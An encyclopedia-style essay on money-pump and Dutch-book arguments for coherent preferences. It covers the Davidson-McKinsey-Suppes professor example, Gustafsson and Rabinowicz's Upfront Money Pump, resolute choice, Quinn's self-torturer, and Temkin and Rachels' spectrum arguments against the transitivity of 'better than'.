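# Money-Pump Arguments and the Demand for Coherence in Moral and Practical Preferences

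## What is a money pump, and what is it supposed to show?

A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, that leads someone to pay for a thing they could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists devise money pumps to criticise patterns of preference. They reason that if a person's preferences would lead them to hand over money for nothing, something is wrong with how those preferences fit together, whatever the person wants. Decision theorists use these arguments to defend expected utility theory, the standard account of rational preference under risk. Moral philosophers have used them to argue that ethical theories should be consistent.

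### The professor and the dean

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, imagined a Mr. S. who can choose among three university jobs: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B because the extra prestige is worth more to him than $500, and B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because a difference of $1,000 outweighs rank. Each preference looks sensible by itself, but together they form a cycle.

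Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story with a dean who takes bribes. The professor starts with contract A. He would rather have C, so he slips the dean $20 and gets it. He would rather have B than C, so he pays another $20. He would rather have A than B, and pays a third time. He now holds the contract he walked in with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is ready to start again. (In the 1955 version the department head charges $25 a time, and the story breaks off as he proposes the third swap.)

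Davidson and his co-authors credited the example to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Their main complaint was Mr. S.'s lack of a rational choice rather than the bribes. They took a choice to be rational when the chooser prefers nothing else on offer, but whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they meant the story to show a man paying for what he could have kept. He traces the term "money pump" to a chapter published ten years later, by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips (1965), in *Emerging technologies for making decisions*.

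The idea of showing that someone is inconsistent by making them lose for certain is older than the money pump. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek credits it to Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1926 that degrees of belief obeying the laws of probability prevent "a book being made against you". Ramsey's "book" is a set of bets on which a person is bound to lose.

### Preferences, prospects and sourings

A *final outcome* is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A *prospect* assigns a probability to each final outcome that might happen. A *sure prospect* has only one possible outcome, as each of the three contracts does.

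Write X ≿ Y for "the agent likes X at least as much as Y". Three further relations follow by definition:

- Preference, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: both hold.
- A preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither holds.

Indifference and a gap are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent might take either option. Improving one option slightly can tell them apart. The online essay *There are no coherence theorems* gives two examples. Someone who is indifferent between two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills, will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg, which shows that they have a gap between the two.

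A *souring* of X, written X−, is just like X except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about. If A is the full professorship, A− might be the full professorship minus $20. Stated with sourings, the pump needs only one payment. The agent swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A−. The last swap tempts him only if his preferences run A ≻ A− ≻ B.

One objection is that there may be no such A−, since a stubborn professor might prefer A to B and yet refuse to pay a cent to get it. Gustafsson answers that anyone who really prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, so there must be something, perhaps very little, that they would give up for it. This assumption may fail for a person who cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as coins of the smallest denomination, because no souring may be small enough. Gustafsson therefore makes the payment a matter of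 chance, so that the agent only risks losing the coin. The payment also need not be in money. It isn't irrational to give away money one doesn't care about, so an exploiter would have to take something else that the person does care about.

### The four axioms and the theorem

Expected utility theory is a claim about the shape of a person's preferences. There is a function u, which gives every final outcome o a number, such that for all prospects X and Y:

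X ≿ Y if and only if Σ u(o)·X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·Y(o)

Here X(o) is the probability of outcome o under X, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The agent ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' values on a single numerical scale.

The formula is based on four conditions on preference, called axioms. XpZ stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise, where p is strictly between 0 and 1.

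- **Completeness.** For any X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. There are no preferential gaps. Someone who can't compare an apple with an orange, and isn't indifferent between them either, violates it.
- **Transitivity.** If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Mr. S. violates it, but so do people without a full circle of preferences. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste, and can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and likes three better. The drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups and not between the ends.
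- **Independence.** If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ. Mixing both options with the same chance of a third thing leaves the preference as it was.
- **Continuity.** If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ. A person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death at all, however small, for the second bar, violates it.

Independence is the hardest of these to see. Someone might prefer $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because the gamble could leave them with nothing. The same person might also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because they could get nothing either way. But the second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each, since two thirds of a one-in-two chance is a one-in-three chance. The person's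 preference violates independence because it reverses when the same chance of nothing is added to both options.

According to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, a person's preferences over prospects with finitely many possible outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u represents them in the way just given. In outline, the proof starts with a best outcome and a worst one. For any outcome o in between, completeness and continuity ensure that the agent finds some lottery between the best and the worst exactly as good as o. The number u(o) is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a complicated prospect with its matching lottery, which reduces the prospect to a single chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise. That chance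 is the weighted average in the formula. Transitivity keeps the resulting comparisons consistent with one another.

The theorem is a mathematical result about which patterns of preference fit which formula. It doesn't mention trades, bribes or losses, and a person who violates one of its axioms can still accept all of it. Yet writers have cited it, and similar results, as proof that anyone who fails to maximise expected utility is open to exploitation. *There are no coherence theorems* argues at length against citing them this way. Unlike the theorem, every money-pump argument needs substantive assumptions about rationality, and those assumptions may be false.

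The theorem leaves open why anyone should obey the axioms, and money-pump arguments are one proposed answer. Gustafsson defends the axioms one at a time. His argument for completeness doesn't presuppose the other three, but his argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes both, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. Rejecting completeness therefore undermines the other arguments too. He concedes that his argument for continuity relies on only something close to a money pump, because the agent's loss is not quite certain.

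### The argument in steps

Put generally, the argument against a pattern of preferences goes like this:

1. There is a possible situation in which these preferences force an otherwise rational agent, who knows what offers are coming, to pay for something the agent could have kept for free.
2. It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
3. If a combination of preferences forces irrationality in some possible situation, then it is irrational to have that combination in any situation.
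4. So it is irrational to have these preferences.

The agent must know what is coming because losing money to someone better informed may show ignorance or bad luck, neither of which is a fault in the agent's preferences. This requirement also undermines the dean's scheme as described above, since a professor who saw all three offers in advance could turn one down. Philosophers disagree about whether a cleverer series of offers would work against someone who looks ahead or sticks to a plan.

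A money pump is *forcing* if the agent's preferences require every step towards the loss. In a weaker kind, the preferences only permit the steps, so the agent might lose or might walk away unharmed. The situation must also be possible, which Gustafsson admits is a real assumption, because some outcomes may be unable to occur in the order a pump requires.

The claim that knowingly paying for nothing is irrational is hard to dispute if read narrowly. It applies only to an agent who prefers X to X−, could end up with X by refusing every offer, and still follows a plan that ends in X−. Even a penny given up for nothing is enough, so the critics' complaint that a pump might cost its victim only pennies does not weaken the claim.

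The argument depends far more on the step from one possible situation to all situations. Most people will never meet the dean. Hájek raises this objection to the parallel argument for degrees of belief. A traveler who goes to Venice risks a painful death in Venice, which they would avoid by staying away, but that possibility is hardly a reason to stay away. We would want to know how likely the death is. Similarly, it is unclear why a merely possible swindler should count against anyone's preferences.

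Gustafsson replies that the argument was never advice about avoiding swindlers. He holds that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to run into. If the professor would be irrational in the dean's office, his preferences are already irrational at home, and the dean only reveals it. So it doesn't matter that cyclic preferences might not harm the person who has them, and might even help. The reply is consistent, but if the argument doesn't depend on actual losses, the imagined loss has to be evidence of some other defect, and the argument's defenders need to explain what that defect is.

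For a money-pump argument to work, people must also be able to avoid the loss by having the recommended preferences. Hájek points out that everyone who violates a given rule will eventually die, but this is no argument for the rule, because everyone who follows it will die too. Gustafsson argues that people who conform to expected utility theory do avoid the loss, even when the offers go on forever, as long as they use foresight.

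### Dutch books and dominance

Philosophers now call Ramsey's "book" a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple case. Someone believes a statement S to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51. They will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if S is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if S is false. Exactly one of the bets will win, so they pay $1.02 to get back $1 and are certain to lose two cents.

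The bettor's situation resembles the professor's, but a Dutch book exposes degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. By itself, it puts no constraint on what a person prefers. The professor could have flawless beliefs about every coin and horse race and still lose his $60. The bettor can also buy both bets at once, whereas a money pump works through a sequence of choices. A Dutch book with several bets also relies on what Hájek calls a package principle, that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of their separate values. The professor's case doesn't rely on this principle, because at each step he compares one whole contract, including the bribe, with another.

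Dominance principles are different again. One option *dominates* another if it is better in some respect and worse in none, and a dominance principle tells the agent to prefer it. The respects can be states of the world, features of an outcome or, in ethics, the people affected. There is no exploiter and there need be no sequence. Consider two gambles over the professor's contracts, decided by the roll of a fair die:

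| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |

Mr. S. prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. So however the die lands, he prefers what Gamble 1 gives him to what Gamble 2 gives him, and by dominance he should prefer Gamble 1. But both gambles offer a one-in-three chance of each job, so they are the same prospect, and he can't coherently prefer a prospect to itself. Gustafsson uses gambles built on this pattern in some of his money pumps, so the two kinds of argument are often combined. The dominance version avoids doubts about foresight or planning, but it won't persuade someone who rejects the dominance principle.

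### From preferences to moral theories

The argument so far concerns what a person prefers. A claim that one outcome is *morally better* than another is true or false regardless of what anyone wants, and accepting it does not by itself expose anyone to losing money through a series of trades. A philosopher could hold that A is morally better than B, B than C, and C than A, and add that money pumps are a problem only for preferences.

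A person can acquire cyclic preferences by letting a theory of what is better guide their choices. Suppose a committed democrat prefers whichever policy a majority prefers. A third of the citizens rank three policies A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the democrat has cyclic preferences even though no citizen does. If the argument against cyclic preferences is sound, it applies to the democrat as much as to Mr. S., even though the democrat's preferences come from following a principle faithfully.

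A moral theory can face the same problem. If it ranks outcomes in a circle, and good people prefer what is better, then perfectly good people will have circular preferences, which someone could exploit with a money pump. The theory's defenders can deny that such preferences are irrational. They can also say that the theory only ranks outcomes and isn't meant to shape anyone's preferences, but shaping preferences is much of what people want a moral theory for.

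Davidson and colleagues thought their formal conditions could apply to judgements of value as well as to preferences, whether valuing something is a kind of belief or a kind of attitude. But a money pump works only on someone who makes choices. To conclude that betterness itself can't be circular, one needs the further premise that it is always rational to prefer the better outcome, and a defender of circular betterness can reject that premise.

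## Can a person with cyclic preferences avoid the loss by looking ahead or keeping to a plan?

A professor who knows all the dean's offers in advance can work out where the swaps lead and stop before the one that would cost him money. But an exploiter can arrange the offers so that a person who looks ahead pays at once, so foresight alone does not defeat the money-pump argument against cyclic preferences, although philosophers commonly thought it did. Against such offers, the professor can instead decide at the start to refuse everything, and keep to that decision when a later offer tempts him.

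### Looking ahead in the standard pump

In the one-payment version of the dean's scheme, the professor starts with A. The dean offers him C, then B, then A−, making each later offer only if he accepted the previous one. As before, the professor prefers A to A−, A− to B, B to C, and C to A, and so he also prefers C to A−.

*Backward induction* means predicting one's last choice first and then choosing earlier in the light of that prediction. The professor reasons like this:

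1. At the last offer he would hold B and could have A−. He prefers A−, so he would accept.
2. At the middle offer he would hold C. Taking B would lead on to A−, so he would really be choosing between A− and C. He prefers C, so he would refuse.
3. At the opening offer, taking C therefore means keeping C. He prefers C to A, so he accepts.

He makes one trade, ends with C and pays nothing. Frederic Schick raised this objection in 1986. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, grants that it stops the old pump. He complains that philosophers were still relying on it in 2020 and 2022, although Wlodek Rabinowicz had published a pump in 2000 that foresight can't stop. (The text really does keep to words of one syllable, so it calls the money pump a "wealth pump".)

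### The Upfront Money Pump

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) reverse the order of the offers. The professor again starts with A, but now accepting an offer ends the trading, and refusing it brings the next offer.

| The dean offers | If the professor accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A− for A | He ends with A− | The dean offers B |
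| B for A | He ends with B | The dean offers C |
| C for A | He ends with C | He keeps A |

The professor accepts the opening offer and pays the dean $20 to keep a contract he already has. This looks absurd, since he could keep it for nothing by refusing three times, but he looks ahead to what he would choose later. If the dean ever offered him C, he would take it, because he prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore get him C, and he prefers B to C, so he would accept B. So refusing the opening offer would get him B, and he prefers A− to B.

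The loss can be as large as the exploiter likes, provided the professor would always pay one cent more for the contract he prefers. In the ruinous version, the dean begins by asking for $1,000,000.02 to let him keep A. Each time the professor refuses, the dean offers the next contract in the cycle for one cent less, until the last offer, which is C for one cent. By the same reasoning as before, the professor pays more than a million dollars at the start. The pump also works on longer cycles, with one extra offer for each extra option.

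### Does looking ahead require too much trust in oneself?

Backward induction has critics. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When they play a known number of rounds, backward induction implies that they should defect in every one, and Reinhard Selten used a similar result to challenge the method. An objection from Ken Binmore and others is more relevant here. A person who reasons backwards has to assume that they would choose rationally even in positions they could reach only by choosing irrationally. But they may have little reason to expect this of themselves after an irrational choice, and such choices might even become a habit.

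The objection is a serious problem for the pump in *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000), which depends on a persistent exploiter. The dean makes the standard offers over three rounds, repeating in the next round any offer the professor refuses. In the final round, the professor would accept whatever the dean offered. Reasoning backward from that round, the professor sees that accepting the opening swap leads to A− and refusing it leads to B, so he accepts and ends up paying.

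Now suppose he expects that, if he accepted the first swap, he would later choose irrationally and end up with C. Refusing is then better, because it leads to B. Accepting would therefore be irrational, and the mistake he predicts would happen only after that irrational choice. His expectations are consistent, and nothing requires him to expect that he would choose rationally after choosing irrationally, so he refuses the swap and avoids the loss.

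He can't escape the Upfront Money Pump this way, because there every choice that backward induction recommends ends the sequence. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume only that the professor chooses rationally at any offer he can reach without having acted irrationally, and that at such offers he expects the same of himself at later ones of that kind. Their proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose it is rational to refuse the opening offer of A−. Then the professor is still rational, and still trusts himself, when the dean offers B.
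2. Suppose it is also rational to refuse B. Then he expects to take C when it comes. But he prefers B to C, so refusing B isn't rational after all, and he would take it.
3. At the opening offer he can foresee this. Refusing would get him B, and he prefers A−. So refusing the opening offer isn't rational either, which contradicts the supposition in step 1.

He must therefore pay. If paying were irrational too, he would have no rational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer that we can consistently suppose that paying is rational, since he may well expect to end with B if he refuses.

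Rabinowicz had earlier believed that a pump of this kind was impossible. He had found a similar sequence of trades in which someone with cyclic preferences passes up a bonus, but passing up a bonus is different from losing something to an exploiter. The Upfront Money Pump replaces the bonus for refusing the last trade with a charge for accepting the first. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) uses the same limited assumption about trust to construct money pumps against people who dislike betting on unknown odds.

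Two other philosophers tried to do without backward induction. Tom Dougherty's victim begins with one unit each of A, B and C. An exploiter offers to swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B plus a fee for one of A. The victim prefers to make each swap whatever they do about the others, so they don't need to predict anything. But this assumes that the goods come in units, that extra units don't change the victim's tastes, and that no swap affects how the victim behaves later. In John Cantwell's version, the victim always pays for something that was available for free, but it may not be the thing they started with. The exploiter could then lose, and the victim could end up better off. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reject both versions as less convincing than their own.

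### Shortsighted people and people who regulate themselves

The Upfront Money Pump works only on people who look ahead. A *myopic* chooser treats each offer as if it were the last. In the dean's office, he would refuse A− and then B because he prefers A to both, and then take C, without paying anything.

A *naive* chooser picks an attractive plan and starts on it without asking whether he will stick to it. With cyclic preferences it is hard to say which plan is attractive, since each of the three contracts is worse than one of the others. Gustafsson uses a rule that excludes an option only if another available option beats it and also beats everything it beats. This rule allows all three contracts but excludes A−, because A beats both A− and B, the only option that A− beats. In the standard pump, a naive professor may set out to get B, make two swaps, and then pay to exchange B for A−, but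 in the Upfront Money Pump he never accepts A−.

| How he chooses | Standard pump | Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Myopically | A− | C |
| Naively | Possibly A− | B or C |
| By looking ahead | C | A− |

An exploiter who has only these two pumps must know how the victim makes choices to pick the right one. In "A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated" (*Mind*, April 2025), Gustafsson presents a single pump that works on all three kinds of chooser, so a person with cyclic preferences can't avoid the loss simply by switching from one of these styles of choosing to another. When the odds are unknown, Elga and Gustafsson still need a separate pump for myopic and naive choosers.

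Arif Ahmed proposed a different way to avoid the loss, called *self-regulation*. A self-regulating person avoids, if they can, any choice that might lead by rational steps to a result they would never pick from the full list of options. The professor would never pick A− from a list that includes A, so he refuses the dean's opening offer.

Gustafsson's main objection is that the proof by contradiction still applies to such a person. If refusing A− leads to B, and the professor prefers A− to B, then refusing is irrational whatever rule he follows. Ahmed can reply that his professor still keeps the $20, but Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether the preferences are rational.

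He also constructs a pump that self-regulation doesn't stop. Suppose the professor holds a ticket that gives him a one-in-three chance of each contract. The dean offers to let him keep the ticket, with no further dealings, for one cent. If he refuses, the dean will wait until the draw and then offer to exchange the contract he has won for the one he prefers to it, for two cents. The professor would accept that exchange whichever contract he had won. Refusing therefore leaves him with a one-in-three chance of each contract, minus two cents, while paying now gives him the same chances minus one cent. He pays now, although he could have kept the ticket for nothing by turning down both offers. Self-regulation can't help because he wouldn't have picked either of these results from the full list, and each answer to the first offer leads to one of them.

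### The case for keeping to a plan

The foresighted professor pays because he doesn't believe he would refuse C when the time came. Some philosophers conclude he has done nothing wrong, since he couldn't ensure at the start that he would keep A and took the best result he could ensure. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational *given his preferences*, but blames those preferences for the professor's inability to trust himself to refuse C.

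Brian Hedden compares the professor at successive moments to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two rational players can end up with a result that is worse for both, and we don't call either irrational. Hedden asks why we should judge one person at two times differently. Gustafsson answers that the players reach the worse result because they want different things. The professor wants the same things throughout, and at each offer he knows exactly what he did before, so he should have no difficulty coordinating with himself.

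If people with cyclic preferences should find it easy to coordinate their choices over time, perhaps they can simply do so. The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* imagines someone with cyclic tastes in pizza toppings who has heard about the scheme and replies, "I'll just refuse the trade." This person may sometimes choose an option they like less than the alternative, but they don't mind because they prefer the final result.

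Philosophers call this *resolute choice*, which means keeping to a plan when one would otherwise choose differently. Edward McClennen developed it at length in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The best argument for it compares two professors with identical cyclic preferences. One predicts that he would take C at the end, treats that as fixed, and pays $20. The other resolves to refuse all three offers, does so, and keeps A without paying. Both agree that A is better than A−. If being rational is about getting what one wants, it is strange to call only the professor who paid rational.

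It also helps to count what the resolute professor gives up. Each plan that avoids the payment requires him to go against his preferences exactly once:

- To keep A, he must refuse C at the end, although he prefers C to A.
- To get C, he must refuse B, although he prefers B to C.
- To get B, he must refuse A−, although he prefers A− to B.

Only the plan that costs him $20 never requires him to go against his preferences. So he can avoid the loss by going against them once, though it may be hard to say which of the three plans he should adopt, because for each plan there is another he prefers.

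Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) describes a case in which restraint of this kind looks like common sense. A man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting and collect $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every week he prefers to take the money. At the top setting he would be in such agony that he would gladly return $10 million to be back at 0, so his preferences form a cycle through all 1,001 settings.

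Quinn advises the man to choose a sensible stopping point in advance and to stop there, even though one more step will still look worth taking when he reaches it. He doesn't tell the man to change his preferences, each of which seems reasonable. Building on this case, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues that such cyclic preferences need not be a mistake, and that rationality may require a person who has them to show restraint.

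An upfront pump for the self-torturer shows the contrast between planning and foresight even more clearly. Suppose an exploiter first asks him for a small fee to leave the dial at 0 for good. If he refuses, the exploiter offers setting 1,000 with $10 million, then 999 with $9,990,000, and so on down to setting 1 with $10,000. If he reasons backwards, he finds that refusing the fee would lead him to setting 1,000, so he pays to keep the device off. With a plan, he could have waited for setting 50 and ended up with $500,000 and perhaps a faint tingle. Few people would say he reasoned better by paying the fee, even though the plan requires him to turn down setting 51, which he would take over 50 in a straight choice between the two.

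### Three ways of being resolute

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice seems plausible only until someone explains how it works. His objections rely on what he calls *decision-tree separability*, the principle that what is rational at a point of choice depends only on what can still be reached from it. When the dean offers C for A, the professor can have C or keep A. If separability is true, it doesn't matter that he refused two earlier offers or that he made a plan. A professor who arrived at the same choice by accident, with the same preferences, would have the same reasons.

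On the simplest version of resoluteness, the professor still prefers C when the dean offers it but refuses it because of his plan. Gustafsson replies that this is plainly irrational. The description of each outcome already includes everything the professor cares about, so if he prefers C all things considered, he has nothing left to weigh against it. David Gauthier argued that the professor has a reason to refuse, because keeping to the plan leaves him better off than if he had never made one. Michael Bratman answered that this comparison gave the professor a good reason to adopt the plan, but not to keep to it at the end. By then he is choosing between A and C, rather than between A and paying, and the plan gives him A when he prefers C.

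A defender of resoluteness can reject Bratman's answer because it assumes separability. Bratman considers only what the professor can gain from here on, while the defender thinks we should judge the whole course of action. On that view, refusing C is rational because it is part of the best overall way of dealing with the dean. Neither side can refute the other without relying on the principle in dispute. Common sense supports separability, since people who let past costs influence their choices often go wrong. But the self-torturer's restraint also seems sensible, and anyone who accepts separability has to explain why the self-torturer should ever stop at the point he chose.

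Gustafsson discusses a case from the economist Mark Machina that also seems to count against separability. A mother has one treat, which she can't divide between her two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. The coin favours Abigail. The mother now wants Abigail to have the treat, although a moment earlier she was indifferent, so what might have happened seems to matter to her. One can answer that she cares about fairness, and that a treat won in a fair draw is a different outcome from a treat given without one. This helps the professor less, because it is harder to see what he gains by being faithful to a plan he made ten minutes ago. (He could also try to escape by redescribing his outcomes, for instance by counting "A− when I could have kept A" as something different from A−.)

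McClennen suggested another version, in which adopting the plan changes what the professor wants. Once he has resolved to keep A, he prefers it to B and C, and no later offer tempts him. Gustafsson replies that if the professor must give up his cyclic preferences to escape, the money-pump argument has succeeded. He adds that changing one's preferences is an extra option, which the original story doesn't include. If we add it, we can also suppose that it requires something unpleasant, such as a week of miserable self-discipline. If it is unpleasant enough, the professor will prefer to pay the dean.

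If there is no rational luck, as Gustafsson holds, a defender can't excuse the professor's cyclic preferences by saying that he changes them only while he is in the dean's office and returns to them afterwards. The defender does better to reject separability and say that the professor can refuse C while still preferring it, since he then doesn't need to change his preferences at all.

On the remaining version, adopting the plan makes the professor unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible. Someone who has decided to refuse an offer may be certain to refuse it, but they could still accept. Odysseus did make himself unable to act, by having his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens, but the rope was an additional option that the professor doesn't have. If the dean sold the professor a similar way to be bound to the plan, the professor would again be paying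 to keep A. Rejecting separability doesn't help here, because that principle concerns what it is rational to do, not what a person is able to do.

Gustafsson also considers a weaker kind of resoluteness, in which a person keeps to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. That won't protect the professor, who prefers C to A, but it may protect people whose preferences have gaps.

### What someone must deny

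Gustafsson lists the assumptions his argument against cyclic preferences depends on. Rejecting some of them gives the professor a way to keep his $20, while rejecting others only lets him say that losing it is no sign of irrationality.

To keep the money, he can reject decision-tree separability and hold to a plan. He can instead reject even the limited form of backward induction, but then he has to explain how he does choose, and choosing myopically or naively leaves him open to the standard money pump. He might also insist that he would pay nothing for what he prefers, or that the dean's sequence of offers is impossible.

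He could instead accept the loss and deny that knowingly paying for nothing is irrational. Or he could deny that an irrational choice in one imaginary office makes his preferences irrational everywhere. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether vulnerability to money pumps shows that cyclic preferences are irrational, and say the question needs another paper. Elga and Gustafsson note that anyone who infers irrationality from exploitability has many objections to answer.

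Cubitt and Sugden (2001) show in *On money pumps* that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. They need further conditions to derive a consistent ranking. For someone with cyclic preferences who looks ahead, rejecting separability seems the most promising of these routes, because the professor then has to go against his preferences only once. He still has to explain why a plan he made before the dean's first offer should count against C when he would rather have C.

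## Can one outcome be better than another in a circle?

The professor's preferences form a circle because of his own tastes in rank and money. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that value itself may be circular, so that A really is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. If so, a person could end up in the professor's position just by judging correctly what is better and wanting it. Their best-known examples, called *spectrum arguments*, lead from a terrible pain to a trivial one through small changes that each seem to make things worse.

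### From a year of agony to a very long hangnail

Rachels devised the first spectrum argument against transitivity in a 1993 undergraduate thesis. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) gives a version with 26 lives of equal length that contain nothing good or bad apart from pain.

| Life | Years of pain | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Excruciating agony |
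| B | 2 | Slightly less than in A |
| C | 4 | Slightly less than in B |
| ... | Doubling each time | Slightly less each time |
| Y | 16,777,216 | Mild |
| Z | 33,554,432 | Slightly less than in Y, like a hangnail |

Most people think B is worse than A, because doubling the length of the pain matters more than slightly reducing its intensity. For the same reason C seems worse than B, and so on down to Z. By transitivity, A must then be better than Z. But a year of the worst torture imaginable seems far worse than a hangnail, even one that lasts 33 million years.

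In *Rethinking the Good*, a short introduction to his 2012 book of the same name, Temkin (2014) describes asking lecture audiences to make two comparisons. The first is between a certain pain and a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. The second is between two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of torture, followed by a pill that erases the memory of it. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. He estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked prefer the shorter pain in the first case and the life with the extra monthly bite in the second, however long the lives last. A show of hands is a rough measure, but it suggests that few people find either judgement strange.

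Perhaps nobody can imagine 33 million years well enough to judge them. Temkin therefore also uses examples with many people living at once. Kraut, in his review of *Rethinking the Good*, describes one that begins with ten people who are severely depressed about six days a week. In the next outcome, fifty people are slightly less depressed for five days a week, and so on, until an enormous population feels "pretty down once a month". Nobody in this example lives unusually long, although the final number of people may be just as hard to imagine.

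Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve raised a more technical objection. Suppose the agony has an intensity of 100 and the hangnail an intensity of 1, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap between them. The intensities run 100, 90.1, 81.2, 73.2 and so on, always falling but never reaching 1, just as Achilles never catches the tortoise in Zeno's paradox. One could then accept every step without having to compare the agony with the hangnail.

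In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson answers that we can make the steps equal. If enough extra time always outweighs a one-point drop in pain intensity, 99 steps lead from 100 to 1. He finds this assumption just as plausible as the one it replaces. People can also tell apart only so many levels of pain, so an infinite series of distinguishable pains is unrealistic.

Temkin used to conclude that betterness isn't transitive. He now thinks his examples show only that we must give up something very plausible, which could be transitivity, the judgement about small steps, or the judgement about the two ends.

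### Acting on these judgements

Suppose a woman faces life Z and always prefers whichever life is better for her. Someone offers to exchange Z for Y, then Y for X, and so on up to A, and finally A for Z, charging a dollar for each trade. If she accepts every offer, she pays $26 to face the same life as before.

Looking ahead would save her from this, but not from the Upfront Money Pump. The exploiter first asks for a dollar to leave her with Z. If she refuses, he will offer her A, then B, then C, and so on to Y, and the dealing ends as soon as she accepts anything. She reasons backwards from the last offer, as the professor did, and finds that she will choose the year of agony if she doesn't pay, so she pays the dollar.

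In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin replies that a money pump shows only that it can be irrational to keep such preferences and act on them repeatedly. He says people want their lives to go well, so they will stop trading before they go broke. Rachels similarly says that a rational person won't make the trades because, from the standpoint of self-interest, trading would be like putting dollar bills down the garbage disposal. He thinks the objection wrongly assumes that a rational person always prefers what is better and acts on that preference.

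This is good advice for someone facing 26 trades. It helps less against the upfront version, because the woman pays only once and has no habit of trading to restrain. To keep her dollar, she would have to refuse Y at the end while still judging it better than Z, and Temkin doesn't explain when she should override her judgement.

Temkin is right that exploitability alone doesn't prove that betterness is transitive. As we saw with the professor, one also needs the premise that it is always rational to prefer the better outcome. But Temkin can't easily reject that premise. In the sense that interests him, A is better than B when there is most reason, from an impartial perspective, to rank A as more desirable. So if betterness is cyclic and cyclic preferences are irrational, people will sometimes have most reason to rank things irrationally.

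Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, presses the point with a case that involves no trading. The woman chooses freely, once, from the whole list of lives. Whichever she picks, another is better. If she concludes that no choice is more rational than any other, she may pick at random and get the year of agony. No one is exploiting her, so caution about exploiters can't help. Handfield thinks that Temkin and Rachels need an account of rational choice that would stop her, and that declining to act on certain preferences without explaining why doesn't provide one.

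Carlson once proposed a rule for the self-torturer, who can turn up his device but never turn it down: he should choose the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. Handfield objects that the rule gives setting 0 a special status, apparently just because the man is already there. The woman choosing from the list doesn't start with any of the options, so the rule would need some other starting point for her.

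Temkin himself stresses how much ordinary reasoning depends on transitivity. Someone choosing among seven cars might test-drive two, drop the worse one, compare the better one with the next car, and repeat with each remaining car, picking one after six comparisons. If betterness could run in a circle, the chosen car might be worse than one the buyer had already dropped.

### Is transitivity part of the meaning of "better"?

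Michael Huemer argues that "better than" is transitive by definition. He says that "x is better than y" means that x has a higher degree of goodness than y, and that a thing's degree of goodness depends on that thing alone. Since "higher than" is transitive for degrees, "better than" must be too.

Temkin answers that people may use the word this way, but a definition can't settle what we have most reason to prefer. That depends on how goodness works. On what he calls the *Internal Aspects View*, an outcome's own features fix its value, whatever we compare it with. We could then score each outcome by itself and rank all the outcomes by their scores. He agrees that betterness would be transitive on this view.

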